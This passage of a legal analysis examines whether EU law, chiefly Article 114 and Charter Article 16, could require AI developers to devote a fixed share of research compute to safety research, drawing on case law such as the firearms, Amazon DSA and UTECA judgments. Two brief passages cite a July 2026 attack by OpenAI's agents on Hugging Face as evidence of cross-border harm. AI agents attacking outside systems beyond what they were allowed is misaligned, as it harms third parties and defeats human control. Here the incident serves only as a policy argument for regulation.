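They also lack comparable evidence of pressure on governments. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues addressed their one-third target to companies and public funders, and it does not bind any state. The nearest equivalent to the tobacco treaty is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the EU has signed. It largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, so it is poor evidence that governments will soon regulate research budgets.

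The case for an EU rule would resemble *Vodafone* if two or three national governments published bills with different minimum shares for safety research, which could happen quickly. Until then, a law that relied only on preventing national laws from diverging would be at serious risk of annulment.

### Updating a law that already harmonises the market

The better argument is that Parliament and Council have already harmonised the rules for general-purpose models and may update them when circumstances or scientific knowledge change, even without new national laws.

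The main authority is *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019). In 2017, after several terrorist attacks, the EU tightened its 1991 firearms directive and, with some exceptions, banned civilians from owning certain semi-automatic weapons. The Czech Republic argued that the amendment served only public security and removed no obstacle to trade. Hungary warned that if judges relied on the purpose of the original law, the legislature could bypass the limits on its powers by amending old laws.

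The Court upheld the amendment, holding that judges must consider an amending law together with the law it amends. Otherwise Parliament and Council might lack the power to amend a directive but could achieve the same result by repealing it and adopting a complete new version. Parliament and Council may adapt a harmonising law to new circumstances or knowledge to protect general interests such as public security, even if that law has already removed every obstacle to trade.

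An amendment to the AI Act does not itself have to prevent a new conflict between national rules. The Act is meant to stop member states from adopting conflicting rules, and if it succeeds, a later amendment will have few differences left to remove. If every amendment had to prevent a new conflict, the legislature could not update its most successful laws.

For a safety share, the argument also requires that the AI Act be a valid internal-market law, that the risks have changed since its adoption, and that the share adapt the existing rules rather than introduce a new policy.

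The AI Act itself is probably valid. Its recitals state that some member states had already explored national rules on AI and that differences between such rules could fragment the market. National restrictions were a real danger. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month, although it acted under existing privacy law.

Legislators could also easily show a change in circumstances by citing the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as evidence that known safeguards are inadequate. Article 114(3) also requires the Commission to take account of new developments based on scientific facts. Whether a fixed share is a sensible response is a separate question of proportionality.

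The last premise is the hardest to defend. When the Court compared the two firearms directives, it found that both regulated the possession, acquisition and transfer of weapons. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties concern models, while the specimen rule concerns how a company divides its research compute. The firearms amendment also improved the marking of weapons to help them move across borders, and an official evaluation had found that national differences were still disrupting the market. A bill containing only the specimen rule would have no provision to help products move across borders and no such finding to support it.

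The AI Act's exclusions for research create a further difficulty. If the Act does not harmonise development work before release, a safety share would extend EU law into a new field, and its supporters would again have to show that national laws are likely to diverge. However, Article 55 already requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's development. A share that funds work on those risks, as a condition for placing models with systemic risk on the EU market, can plausibly count as a stronger version of the same duty.

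The requirement of a high level of protection supports such an amendment but cannot replace the missing link to the market, because it only guides how Parliament and Council use Article 114 and gives them no extra power.

The EU institutions already use Article 114 to amend the AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a February compromise text for the Digital Omnibus, cites only Article 114 as its legal basis. This is weak evidence that the article could support a minimum share for safety research, because the Omnibus mostly simplified existing duties, and companies had little reason to contest its legal basis.

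The Court would probably accept Article 114 as the basis for an amendment. Scholars have criticised the Court for relaxing the test since *Tobacco Advertising*, and its firearms judgment gives legislators considerable freedom to update existing laws. The Court would be more likely to object if legislators used the recitals only to describe the value of research, without explaining how the minimum share relates to models on the EU market.

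### The industry and research articles and the unanimity clause

Two other parts of the treaty seem closer to the subject, but they mainly provide for public support. Article 173, on industry, allows the EU to support member states' efforts to make companies more competitive. It expressly excludes harmonisation of national laws, as well as measures that could distort competition or that contain tax provisions. The EU could use it to help companies develop safety tools, but not to impose the specimen rule on them.

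Articles 179 to 188, on research, let the EU run funding programmes, coordinate national policies and set up joint undertakings with companies. They contain no general ban on harmonisation like the one in Article 173. Article 182(5) also allows measures necessary for the European research area, in which researchers and knowledge are supposed to move freely. But under Article 4(3) of the treaty, EU action on research must not prevent member states from exercising their own powers. A compulsory share for private companies would be a bold use of articles that mostly concern programmes and cooperation.

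The EU could use these articles to make safety spending a condition of its own support. For instance, it could require companies that receive a research grant, or time on a publicly funded supercomputer, to use 20% of that support for safety. Providers with enough money and chips of their own could avoid the condition by not applying.

Opponents might argue that a law based on Article 114 evades Article 173's ban on harmonising industrial policy. Under *Tobacco Advertising*, the legislature may not use one treaty article to get around an express ban on harmonisation in another. If the recitals presented the safety share as a way to build a European safety industry, a court might conclude that Parliament and Council were using Article 114 to harmonise industrial policy. But the ban does not prevent a genuine internal-market law from affecting industry. The legal basis depends on the law's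 main purpose and content, so legislators would be wise to present any industrial benefits as side effects.

If Article 114 could not support the legislation, the EU might still use Article 352, which allows it to act when necessary to achieve one of the treaties' objectives and no other article gives it the power. Those objectives include the internal market and scientific and technological progress, so a minimum share for safety research could qualify. But every government in the Council must agree, and the European Parliament must consent. Under German law, Germany's representative may agree only after the national legislature has passed a law authorising it.

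Article 352 does not permit harmonisation where the treaties exclude it, even by unanimous vote, so the legislature could not use it to avoid the ban in Article 173. The unanimity requirement would also let one government worried about its own AI industry block the law, whereas under Article 114 that government could be outvoted.

### Why a levy would count as a tax

A levy that funds safety research elsewhere faces an obstacle in Article 114(2), which excludes "fiscal provisions" from the internal-market power. In *Commission v Council* (C-338/01, 2004), a case about cooperation between countries in recovering unpaid taxes, the Court interpreted this term to cover all areas of taxation, including the rules on how taxes are collected as well as those on who pays and how much.

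The specimen rule avoids the exclusion because no public authority receives any money. The provider keeps its compute and uses part of it for a required purpose. A levy would take money from the provider to fund outside research, whether or not that research concerned the provider's models. It would in substance be a tax on AI developers, with the revenue reserved for a particular use.

A tax would require a different treaty article. Article 113 covers indirect taxes, such as value-added tax, and Article 115 is the usual basis for harmonising direct taxes, such as those on profits. Both require unanimity in the Council, which only has to consult Parliament. A levy based on a company's research budget looks more like a direct tax, and Article 115 allows only directives, which member states must turn into national law.

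Compulsory payments can still rest on Article 114 if they are closely connected to a regulatory scheme. Banks in the EU's banking union had to build up the Single Resolution Fund, which helps restructure or wind down failing banks without relying on taxpayers. The 2014 regulation behind the fund is based on Article 114. Riskier banks paid more relative to their size, and the money went towards managing a danger that banks themselves create.

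The Court of Justice described these contributions in *Landesbank Baden-Württemberg* (C-584/20 P, 2021) as following the logic of insurance and encouraging banks to take less risk. This description helps distinguish them from an ordinary tax, although the case did not decide what counts as a fiscal provision. Governments were still cautious and used a separate treaty to transfer nationally collected contributions to the common fund.

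Supervisory fees, like the one at issue in the Meta and TikTok judgments, avoid the exclusion in a simpler way, because companies pay the cost of their own supervision. A similar fee could fund AI Office staff and evaluations of the paying companies' models. It might also fund research into better test methods, if the AI Office needed them to do its work.

The connection weakens as the money is spent on things less closely related to supervision. If evaluating one provider's models costs EUR 2 million a year, a fee of about that amount covers work the provider has made necessary. If the same provider had to pay EUR 200 million for general research on AI safety, the other EUR 198 million would be hard to describe as a fee. Legislators could model the fund on the banks' contributions and set payments according to the risk of each provider's models. But nobody can calculate what a loss of control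 over an AI model would cost, whereas a bank can estimate the cost of its own failure with some confidence. Unless the fund had a narrow purpose and a defensible formula, the Court would probably treat the payment as a tax.

### Research carried out outside the EU

Several of the most capable providers do much of their research in the United States, and the specimen rule would still count that research. Whether the EU may do this depends partly on international law, which limits a state's power to regulate conduct abroad.

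The closest precedent is *Air Transport Association of America* (C-366/10). From 2012 the EU required airlines to hold emission allowances for flights that took off from or landed at its airports. The allowances had to cover the whole flight, so an airline flying from San Francisco to London had to count the fuel burned over America and the Atlantic as well as over Europe. American airlines and their trade association argued that this violated the sovereignty of other countries.

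In a 2011 Grand Chamber judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the scheme. It held that the scheme applied only to aircraft that used EU airports, and that the EU could require companies to meet its criteria as a condition of commercial activity on its territory. Advocate General Kokott, the Court's adviser in the case, had reasoned that take-off and landing are essential parts of every flight, so an EU airport provided an adequate link to the whole journey, according to a Court press release on her opinion.

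Placing a model on the EU market is a similar voluntary step, and the AI Act already uses that step as a basis to regulate conduct abroad. Under recital 106, providers must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law wherever they trained the model.

EU cosmetics law makes market access depend on how companies do research abroad. In *European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* (C-592/14, 2016), the Court held that the EU could keep cosmetics off its market if their ingredients had been tested on animals outside the EU and the companies used the results to prove safety in the EU. Using the results to sell a product in the EU connected the tests to the EU, wherever they took place.

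The specimen rule lacks this close connection. The airline scheme counted the emissions of each flight to or from EU airports. The specimen rule is closer to charging an airline with one daily flight to Paris for the emissions of all its flights, including those between Dallas and Tokyo. Greenhouse gases also affect the EU's climate wherever an aircraft emits them, whereas an experiment in California on a model that never reaches European customers may have no effect in the EU.

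The AI Act's fines, which depend on worldwide turnover, are of limited help as a precedent. They use turnover to set the size of the penalty for breaking an EU duty, whereas the specimen rule would use worldwide compute to set the duty itself.

A supporter could reply that dangerous AI research can cause harm across borders before anyone releases a model, as the July incidents suggest. This would justify some rules on research abroad, particularly for highly capable models connected to the internet, but not a requirement that the amount of safety research rise with every experiment the company runs, including harmless ones.

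The requirement would be easier to defend if it counted only research that contributes to models placed, or intended to be placed, on the EU market. A provider with 1,000 units of research compute might use 700 for such models and 300 for products sold only in other countries. With a 20% minimum, it would have to devote 140 units to safety research instead of 200. If it sold the same models everywhere, nearly all its research would still count. But companies would argue about which experiments contributed to which model, and the AI Office would need records from laboratories outside the EU to check their claims.

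Winning in court may not be enough for the EU to enforce a minimum safety share. After the EU included foreign airlines in its emissions scheme, countries with about three-quarters of the world's population denounced the decision. The United States, China and India adopted laws that could be used to stop their airlines from complying. The EU suspended the airline rule for most flights to and from other continents, even though it had won in court. The US government could respond to a safety share in a similar way, or a provider could withhold its newest model from European customers.

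### Why the EU would have to act instead of its member states

A law based on Article 114 must also respect subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposal, and the Commission normally has to review it if the objections represent at least a third of their votes. After adoption, the Court checks whether the legislature had adequate reasons to prefer EU action.

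The specimen rule should pass this check. Providers usually develop one model for the whole market, and the AI Office already supervises them for all member states. In *Philip Morris*, the companies argued that member states could protect health themselves. The Court accepted EU action because health protection was tied to the aim of a single market, which separate national rules would undermine. The same reasoning applies to a safety share that decides whether a model can be sold across the EU. A lack of national plans weakens the case under Article 114, but here it makes it easier to argue that member states will not achieve the aim on their own.

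## How far the Charter protects a company's control over its research budget

Even with a sound legal basis, a safety share would have to respect the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the Charter recognises. The specimen rule clearly restricts this freedom, because it limits how a company can use its own compute. The restriction would probably still be lawful. The EU courts give the legislature a lot of room to regulate companies, and in November 2025 the General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its systemic-risk duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA). A provider's challenge would have a better chance if Parliament and the Council could not explain how they arrived at 20%.

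### A company's right to use its own resources

Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business only in accordance with EU and national law, which is guarded wording for a fundamental right. It protects the freedom to carry on an economic activity, freedom of contract and free competition. It does not mention nationality, so an American provider could probably rely on it too.

In the copyright case *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014), the Court of Justice held that Article 16 includes a company's right to use freely "the economic, technical and financial resources available to it", within the limits of its liability for its own acts. This definition of the freedom to conduct a business is the one that matters most for a safety share. Two film companies wanted UPC Telekabel, an Austrian internet provider, to block a website that offered their films without permission. An Austrian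 appeal court ordered the block but let UPC Telekabel choose the method. The company objected that its customers could get around any block and that some methods cost too much.

A legal duty interferes with this right if it may cost the company a lot, have a considerable impact on how it organises its activities, or require difficult and complex technical solutions. The General Court repeated this test in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). The specimen rule would have at least two of these effects. A provider with 1,000 units of research compute that now uses 50 for safety would have to move 150 units from other projects, and some of its teams would have to change what they work on.

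Most regulation affects how a company uses its resources only as a side effect. A cybersecurity duty, for example, specifies what a provider must protect but not how much it must spend. The specimen rule regulates the allocation itself, so it would be hard to find a clearer example of the restriction described in *UPC Telekabel*. The judgment's qualification about liability helps the rule's supporters a little, because a company's control over its resources may end where it is responsible for dangers it creates.

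### Whether the essence of the freedom would survive

An interference with a Charter right is lawful under Article 52(1) if it is provided for by law, respects the essence of the right and is proportionate. It must also serve an objective of general interest that the EU recognises or protect other people's rights. Preventing large-scale harm from AI would easily meet this last condition.

A regulation would count as law, but its terms must also be clear enough. *AGET Iraklis* (C-201/15, 2016) concerned a Greek cement company that wanted to close a plant. Greek law let the authorities refuse to authorise mass redundancies after considering the labour market, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy. The Court of Justice accepted an authorisation requirement in principle, because the employer could still make people redundant in some cases. It rejected the Greek system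 because the national economy was not an acceptable ground and the other two criteria were so general that an employer could not tell when the authorities would refuse.

The specimen rule's fixed percentage is cruder than the alternatives, but it avoids that problem under the Charter, provided that the law defines research compute and safety research. The risk-proportionate duty, which sets no figure, is more exposed to it, as is any version in which the AI Office would have to approve a provider's research plan as "sufficient".

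The law would not have to settle in advance every detail of how the spending share is calculated. In October 2026 the General Court ruled on a dispute over the number of people using Stripchat, a video platform. Stripchat had reported about 31 million monthly users in the EU, while the Commission put the figure at about 62 million. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the judges accepted that the Commission could reject a platform's figure without having adopted a counting method, if it gave sufficient reasons. That case concerned which platforms have extra duties, and a court would probably expect more precision before it upheld a fine for missing a required percentage.

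The essence of a right is the part that no public interest can justify removing. The leading case for Article 16 is the Court of Justice's *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013). Sky, a pay-television company, held exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria and said it spent several million euros a year on licences and production. The public broadcaster ORF had been paying Sky EUR 700 a minute for short news reports. EU rules then limited the price to the extra cost of giving ORF access to the satellite signal, and that cost was zero.

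The Court upheld the limit. Sky could still broadcast the matches and sell the rights to others, so the rule left the core of its business intact. The legislature was entitled to put the public's access to information above Sky's freedom of contract.

By this standard the specimen rule respects the essence of the freedom. A provider could still develop models, sell them and decide how to use four-fifths of its research compute. It could also keep the results of its safety research and use them in its own products, whereas Sky had to hand material to a competitor for nothing. But Sky's burden was much smaller in one respect, because its competitors could use at most 90 seconds, less than 2% of a 90-minute match, and only in general news programmes. A minimum of 80 or 90% for safety would be a different case, because the company would then be mainly a research institute, with products as a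 secondary activity.

The judgment most favourable to providers is *Alemo-Herron* (C-426/11, 2013). A London council had outsourced its leisure services, and the staff later transferred to a private company, Parkwood. Their contracts tied their pay to agreements made by a local government bargaining body, in which Parkwood could not take part. The Court held that Parkwood did not have to follow agreements made after it took over the staff, because having to do so would restrict its freedom of contract so severely as to threaten the essence of the freedom to conduct a business.

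A provider could argue that a safety share likewise binds it to a figure it cannot negotiate. But if that were enough, every tax rate and emission limit would violate the essence of the freedom, since companies cannot negotiate those either. The argument would be stronger if the law obliged providers to follow whatever percentage a private standards body or a group of competitors set from time to time. Even then it might fail, because labour lawyers criticised *Alemo-Herron* heavily, and in *Asklepios* (C-680/15, 2017) the Court accepted a similar pay clause because German law gave the new employer ways to change it.

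A rule can respect the essence of the freedom to conduct a business and still burden a company too heavily. In *Scarlet Extended* (C-70/10, 2011), a Belgian society of authors and composers wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for illegal music files, indefinitely and at its own expense. The Court rejected this demand, holding that such a "complicated, costly, permanent" system would seriously infringe the provider's freedom.

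All three adjectives could describe the specimen rule. But Scarlet would also have had to inspect its customers' communications, which would have affected their privacy and freedom to receive information, and EU law already prohibited such general monitoring. The filter was also meant to protect copyright holders, while a safety share is meant to protect the public.

Three years later the Court accepted the order against UPC Telekabel because the company could choose the measures that best suited its resources and could avoid penalties by proving that it had taken all reasonable ones. The specimen rule also lets the provider choose its safety projects, but it offers no such defence. A company that spent only 15% because it had run out of useful safety experiments would still break the law.

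The Court thought the defence of reasonable measures was justified in particular because UPC Telekabel had not itself infringed the copyright. An AI developer is in a weaker position, because it creates the model that poses the risk. The legislature can therefore ask more of it than of a company that carries other people's data.

It is debatable whether an open-ended duty burdens a company less than a fixed one. The Court's adviser in the case thought that an order without specified measures did not strike a fair balance, and *UPC Telekabel Wien, Case C-314/12, Court of Justice of the European Union* (2014), a commentary on the judgment, found it surprising that the Court treated the freedom to choose measures as a benefit to the company. An internet provider that has to guess what is reasonable may do too little and pay a penalty, or do too much and annoy its customers. An AI provider subject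 to the specimen rule would at least know how much it had to spend.

### How strictly the courts would review the rule

Most challenges to economic legislation fail because judges review the legislature's choices leniently. This standard of review goes back to *Fedesa* (C-331/88, 1990). The EU had banned the use of certain hormones for fattening livestock, and makers and distributors of veterinary medicines argued that there was no scientific evidence of harm. The Court of Justice held that in a field where the legislature has to make political choices, a measure is disproportionate only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its objective. National authorities disagreed about the hormones and consumers were worried, so the Council could ban them, even at considerable cost to some traders.

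The Court applied a stricter review in *Digital Rights Ireland* (C-293/12, 2014). An EU directive required telecoms companies to keep records, for between six months and two years, of when, where and with whom practically everyone in Europe communicated. The Court declared the directive invalid because it did not limit this intrusion to what was strictly necessary. It explained that the legislature's discretion can be narrower depending on the field, the nature of the right, the seriousness of the interference and the purpose of the measure.

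A provider would want the strict standard, but these factors mostly point the other way:

- The field is technically complex, and experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and what would make it safer.
- Article 16 is open to a broader range of public intervention than the right to privacy, as the Court emphasised in *Sky Österreich*.
- Control over a fifth of a research budget is a serious matter for a company, but it affects nobody's private life.
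- The purpose is to protect the public from harm on a large scale.

The lenient standard should therefore apply. The factor most likely to change this is the seriousness of the interference, which grows with the percentage. Judges might look more closely at a required share of 50% than at one of 10%.

The Court can examine a measure carefully even when its review is lenient. A 2014 case note, *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information*, describes the Court's examination of Article 16 in *Sky Österreich* as very thorough. The Court considered whether a less restrictive rule, such as one that let Sky recover part of the price of its licence, would have worked as well. It concluded that some broadcasters might then have been unable to afford the reports.

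### Amazon's challenge to its systemic-risk duties

The *Amazon* judgment is the closest precedent for a safety share because it concerns costly duties that EU law imposes on large technology companies to reduce systemic risk. Under the DSA, an online platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, and the Commission has designated it. Amazon reported that its store exceeded this number, and the Commission designated the store in April 2023.

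A designated company must assess the systemic risks of its service and, where necessary, change the service to reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, publish an archive of its advertisements, give researchers access to data and pay the supervisory fee. Amazon argued that the law behind the designation violated five Charter rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. It did not dispute its user numbers.

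The General Court agreed that the duties interfered with the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 but found the interference justified. It noted that Amazon could still run its marketplace, and Amazon did not claim that the law affected the essence of that freedom. The dispute was therefore about proportionality, on which Amazon made three main arguments.

Amazon first argued that marketplaces cause no systemic risk because, unlike banks, they are not interconnected and cannot cause each other to fail. The judges replied that the DSA covers risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not the platforms form a system. Shoppers could buy dangerous products on Amazon's store, and a larger audience meant more people could buy them.

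Amazon also argued that the law could have been milder by leaving marketplaces out, assessing each platform individually, or treating the 45-million-user threshold as a presumption that a platform could rebut. The judges held that the existence of a less restrictive option did not by itself prove a violation of Article 16. They also doubted that the alternatives would work as well, because leaving marketplaces out would ignore the risks they pose, and case-by-case assessment would delay the duties and use up the Commission's resources.

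Amazon and a German trade association complained of complex changes to IT systems but did not estimate their cost. The judges added that even significant costs could be justified, given the importance of consumer protection.

Scholars disagree about how far the judgment separates the DSA from financial regulation. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, reads it as a break with the banking analogy and points out that the AI Act also uses the concept of systemic risk. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, replies that the court rejected only the requirement of interconnectedness. In his view, the DSA still resembles banking supervision because it singles out the largest companies, acts before harm occurs and relies on lenient judicial review. His point about lenient review is clearly correct on Article 16, and it matters more for a safety share than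 the disagreement does. An AI developer also could not escape a spending rule by arguing that its model has no connection to its competitors' models.

In the Amazon judgment, the judges accepted that giving researchers access to platform data helps to reduce systemic risks, because the research helps to detect and understand them. A government defending a safety share could cite this as authority that research itself can reduce risk. The AI Act is also less strict than the DSA on one point that Amazon raised, because a provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk.

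Other differences favour the providers. The DSA requires platforms to perform certain tasks but lets them decide how much to spend. It has no equivalent of a rule that limits spending on other research to four times the spending on safety research. Amazon also presented its case on costs badly. An AI developer with proper accounts could show which projects it would have to cancel, and the court would have to address that evidence.

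The most questionable part of the judgment is its treatment of milder alternatives. Article 52(1) allows only limits that are *necessary*, and even under *Fedesa* the legislature must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures. Under the lenient standard, judges normally check that choice less closely, but it still matters. The Court of Justice could correct this point and still dismiss Amazon's case, because the General Court also found the alternatives less effective.

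The judgment is not final, because Amazon has appealed (Tar, 2026, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*) and the Commission has brought its own appeal on a procedural point. No ruling on either appeal is known yet. Appeals can concern only points of law, according to the court's press release, *DSA* (2025), so Amazon cannot use its appeal to supply the missing cost estimates. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, had already lost a similar case in September 2025, according to the legal journal eucrim.

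### Facts the legislature must be able to produce

Even under lenient review, the legislature must be able to show what it based its decision on. The leading case, *Spain v Council* (C-310/04, 2006), also concerned a percentage. The EU had reformed its cotton subsidies and kept 35% of the old support as a payment tied to growing cotton. Spain argued that this was too little to keep cotton farming profitable. The Commission's profitability study had left out some labour costs, including the work of farmers and their families, and nobody had examined the effects on local cotton-processing factories.

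The Court of Justice annulled the new cotton scheme because the Council had failed to show that it had considered all the relevant facts when choosing the 35% figure. The Court did not decide that the figure itself was wrong. It kept the scheme in force until the Council adopted a new one, so the farmers did not immediately lose their payments.

In *Amazon*, the General Court held that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment and that mistakes in one do not by themselves make a law disproportionate. Parliament and Council may therefore get their facts from other sources, such as expert hearings or a published study, but *Amazon* does not remove the need to have them.

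For the specimen rule, the basic facts would include how much research compute providers now use for safety, what they would have to give up to reach 20%, and whether there is enough useful safety research to absorb the extra compute. None of this is publicly known. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues gave no calculation for their one-third target, and OpenAI's 20% was a promise about its own chips. A law that borrowed either number without further support would be hard to defend.

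Changing the percentage late in the negotiations would be especially risky. If the Commission proposed 10% on the basis of a study and Parliament obtained 30% in the final round, the study would support a minimum share, but perhaps not one that high. The negotiators would need evidence for 30%, or at least a recorded reason why the study also supported it. The safest course would be to require providers to disclose their actual shares first, and to set the percentage a few years later, once they had reported them.

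### Property, scientific freedom and equal treatment

A provider would probably also invoke other Charter rights, as Amazon did. Article 17 protects property, and the provider could argue that the law interferes with its use of its chips. This is more plausible than Amazon's claim, because the General Court regarded the DSA's duties as administrative burdens that left Amazon in possession of its platform. But Article 17 allows the law to regulate the use of property as far as the general interest requires. The provider would keep its chips, so it could not demand compensation for losing them.

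Article 17 also does not protect mere commercial opportunities, such as the profit that a cancelled project might have earned. Existing contracts are a harder case. Sky could not invoke Article 17 partly because it bought its football rights in August 2009, when the EU rule on news reports was already in force. A provider that rented a data centre before anyone proposed a safety share could argue that its situation was different. This is a good reason for a transition period.

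Article 13 provides that scientific research shall be free of constraint. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-66/18, 2020), about a law that drove the Central European University out of Budapest, the Court of Justice relied on the article's guarantee of academic freedom. The Court has not decided how far commercial AI developers can invoke the article. The specimen rule does not ban any topic or dictate results, but it does limit how much other research a company may do. The more serious objection would arise if the definition of safety research required officials to decide, experiment by experiment, whether a line of inquiry was scientifically worthwhile, because they would then be judging the content of research. An audit that only checked an experiment's stated purpose would be less intrusive.

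Under Article 20's equal treatment rule, the law may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective reason. A small provider that has just crossed the compute threshold could object to having to spend the same percentage as Google. But a percentage already adjusts to size, and in *Amazon* the General Court accepted a single numerical threshold because it was neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate. An objection based on an excellent safety record would also be unlikely to succeed, because the court said in the same case that effective checks in the past did not rule out future risks.

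Amazon's fifth claim, based on Article 7, could be more useful to an AI developer. Article 7 protects private life, which in EU law can include a company's confidential information. The court applied a stricter test to this claim, asking whether the DSA's disclosure duties were limited to what was *strictly necessary*. However, it allowed more interference with business matters than with personal ones. Amazon still lost, partly because the advertising archive revealed only a limited part of its activities and researchers had to keep its data confidential.

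Courts might review a requirement to publish a provider's research budget more closely than a requirement to spend 20% of it on safety. A law that restricted detailed compute records to the AI Office, and made public at most the overall safety share, would be easier to defend than one that made everything public.

### How a challenge would reach the courts

Because the *Plaumann* test is strict, a provider would normally have to challenge a Commission decision addressed to it and argue in the same case that the safety share is unlawful (a plea of illegality).

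A company can raise such a plea before the Commission has enforced any of the duties. In *Amazon*, the company did so by challenging its designation. The Commission objected that Amazon was really attacking the duties, which had no direct legal connection with the designation. The judges rejected this objection because the purpose of the designation was to make the duties apply.

The Commission won the case but lost on this point, which it has appealed to the Court of Justice (C-47/26 P). It argues that the General Court wrongly allowed the plea, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

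If the General Court was right, a provider could contest a decision that places its model in the upper tier and challenge the safety share in the same case. Only providers that receive such a decision could do this, either because the Commission designates their model or because it rejects their arguments against the presumption. A provider that accepts the classification after its model crosses the compute threshold has no decision to challenge. If the Commission wins its appeal, even providers with a decision might have to wait until the Commission enforced the safety share before they could challenge it.

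A second way to challenge the safety share is through national courts. *Sky Österreich* began with a dispute before the Austrian broadcasting authorities, and *Digital Rights Ireland* came from courts in Ireland and Austria. An AI developer normally has no national supervisor to sue, but a contract dispute might work instead. If a provider cut a customer's compute to meet the 20% safety share and the customer sued in Germany, the German court could ask the Court of Justice whether the share was valid. The dispute would have to be genuine, because the Court refuses to answer hypothetical questions and has turned away cases the parties had staged.

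The last way to challenge the rule is to break it and contest the fine. If the AI Act's existing penalties applied to a minimum safety share, the provider would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If it won, the courts would annul the fine and refuse to apply the rule in that case. The rule would formally remain in force for everyone else, although the Commission could hardly keep enforcing it.

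All these routes are slow, and a provider would probably have to comply in the meantime. Amazon waited more than two and a half years from its designation to the first judgment. It asked the courts to suspend the duty to publish its advertising archive while the case was pending. The president of the General Court agreed, but the Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024. Tweakers' *EU-Hof* reports that the Court considered serious and irreparable harm to Amazon likely, yet gave more weight to the public interest in applying the DSA on time. It was not certain that the harm would threaten Amazon's existence or long-term development. A large AI developer would have trouble showing that a 20% share posed such a threat, even though it could never recover the compute it had used to comply.

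## Existing EU duties on companies to fund investment or carry out studies

No EU court has ruled on a safety share, so a provider and the Commission would both argue from existing duties in other industries. Broadcasters must invest in films, oil and gas producers must create storage for carbon dioxide, and makers of medicines and cosmetics will have to pay for wastewater treatment. Pharmaceutical and chemical companies must complete studies before they can sell their products. The film duty is closest to the specimen rule, because it requires a company to invest a percentage of its resources and lets the company choose the projects. None of these duties requires a company to spend a fixed share on research whose results nobody can specify in advance.

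### Investment in European films

Spain required broadcasters whose channels showed recent films to invest 5% of the previous year's operating revenue in new European films for cinema and television. They had to spend 60% of that money on films in one of Spain's official languages. UTECA, an association of commercial broadcasters, challenged the duty before the Spanish Supreme Court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

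The European Court of Justice upheld both percentages in *Unión de Televisiones Comerciales Asociadas (UTECA) v Administración General del Estado* (2009). The judges found nothing in the case file to show that the 5% duty restricted free movement between member states in practice. The language quota did restrict it, but protecting a language can justify a restriction. The quota covered 60% of the 5%, or 3% of revenue, and the judges found nothing in the file to show that this was too much.

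The Court reviewed Spain's 5% figure only lightly. It did not ask how Spain had arrived at the figure or whether 2% would have been enough, which in effect left the broadcasters to prove that 5% was excessive. A government defending the specimen rule would probably quote those paragraphs of the judgment first.

The judgment would support an EU spending requirement less than it seems to. The judges assessed a national law against the rules on free movement. The EU's television directive left member states free to adopt stricter rules of their own, so the judges did not have to decide whether the EU itself could impose such a duty. They also did not discuss the freedom to conduct a business, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding only in December 2009, nine months after the judgment.

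The percentages are also hard to compare, because one is a share of revenue and the other a share of research compute. Suppose a provider earns EUR 10 billion a year and spends EUR 5 billion on research compute. The specimen rule would require it to commit EUR 1 billion to safety, which is 10% of its revenue and more than three times the Spanish language quota. If the same provider spent only EUR 1 billion on research compute, the required amount would be 2% of its revenue.

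Spanish law defined the works that companies had to fund. A television film, for example, was a self-contained work of more than 60 minutes with an ending. The Commission objected that Spain had set no criteria for the films' cultural value. The European Court of Justice replied that language and culture are intrinsically linked, and noted that the Commission could not say what the missing criteria should be. A spending duty can therefore be lawful even if no official judges the quality of what companies fund. That would help the specimen rule, although it is much easier to tell whether a film is in Catalan than whether an experiment on human feedback is safety research or product development.

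In UTECA's case, the Court of Justice also held that the duty was not state aid. Although film producers benefited from it, the money came from the broadcasters and not from the state. The same reasoning should apply if a provider could meet its safety share by paying a university laboratory.

### Streaming services and the Netflix case

Under Article 13(2) of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as amended in 2018, a member state that requires its own media companies to fund European works may also require contributions from services based in other member states that target its audience. The contributions must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and services with a low turnover or a small audience are exempt. The directive rests on the treaty articles on establishment and services and permits national contributions without imposing any, so it is weak authority for a minimum share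 set by the EU.

Article 13(3) limits the contribution to revenue earned in the country that demands it. The specimen rule has no such limit. If it did, a provider with 1,000 units of research compute and a quarter of its revenue in the EU would owe 50 units (20% of 250) instead of 200. The limit would also weaken the objection that the EU was regulating research in California.

The most detailed recent dispute comes from Belgium, where the French Community is responsible for the cultural policy of French-speaking Belgians. In December 2023 it raised the contributions that broadcasters and streaming services must make to audiovisual production. *Netflix's challenge to the new system of contributions to audiovisual production* (Hermanns, 2026) reports that the highest rate had been 2.2% of turnover. From 2027 the rates will run from zero for companies with a turnover below EUR 700,000 to 9.5%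 for those with EUR 150 million or more. For a foreign service, only revenue from the French-speaking Belgian market counts. Companies can contribute by investing in new productions or by paying into a public film centre.

Netflix asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul several parts of the new rules, and Disney intervened on its side. Disney argued that no study connected the rates to the needs of the market, and that nobody had shown that French-speaking Belgian producers could absorb so much money. AI developers would similarly object that no study connected the required share to the needs of safety research, and that nobody had shown there were enough useful safety experiments to absorb the money.

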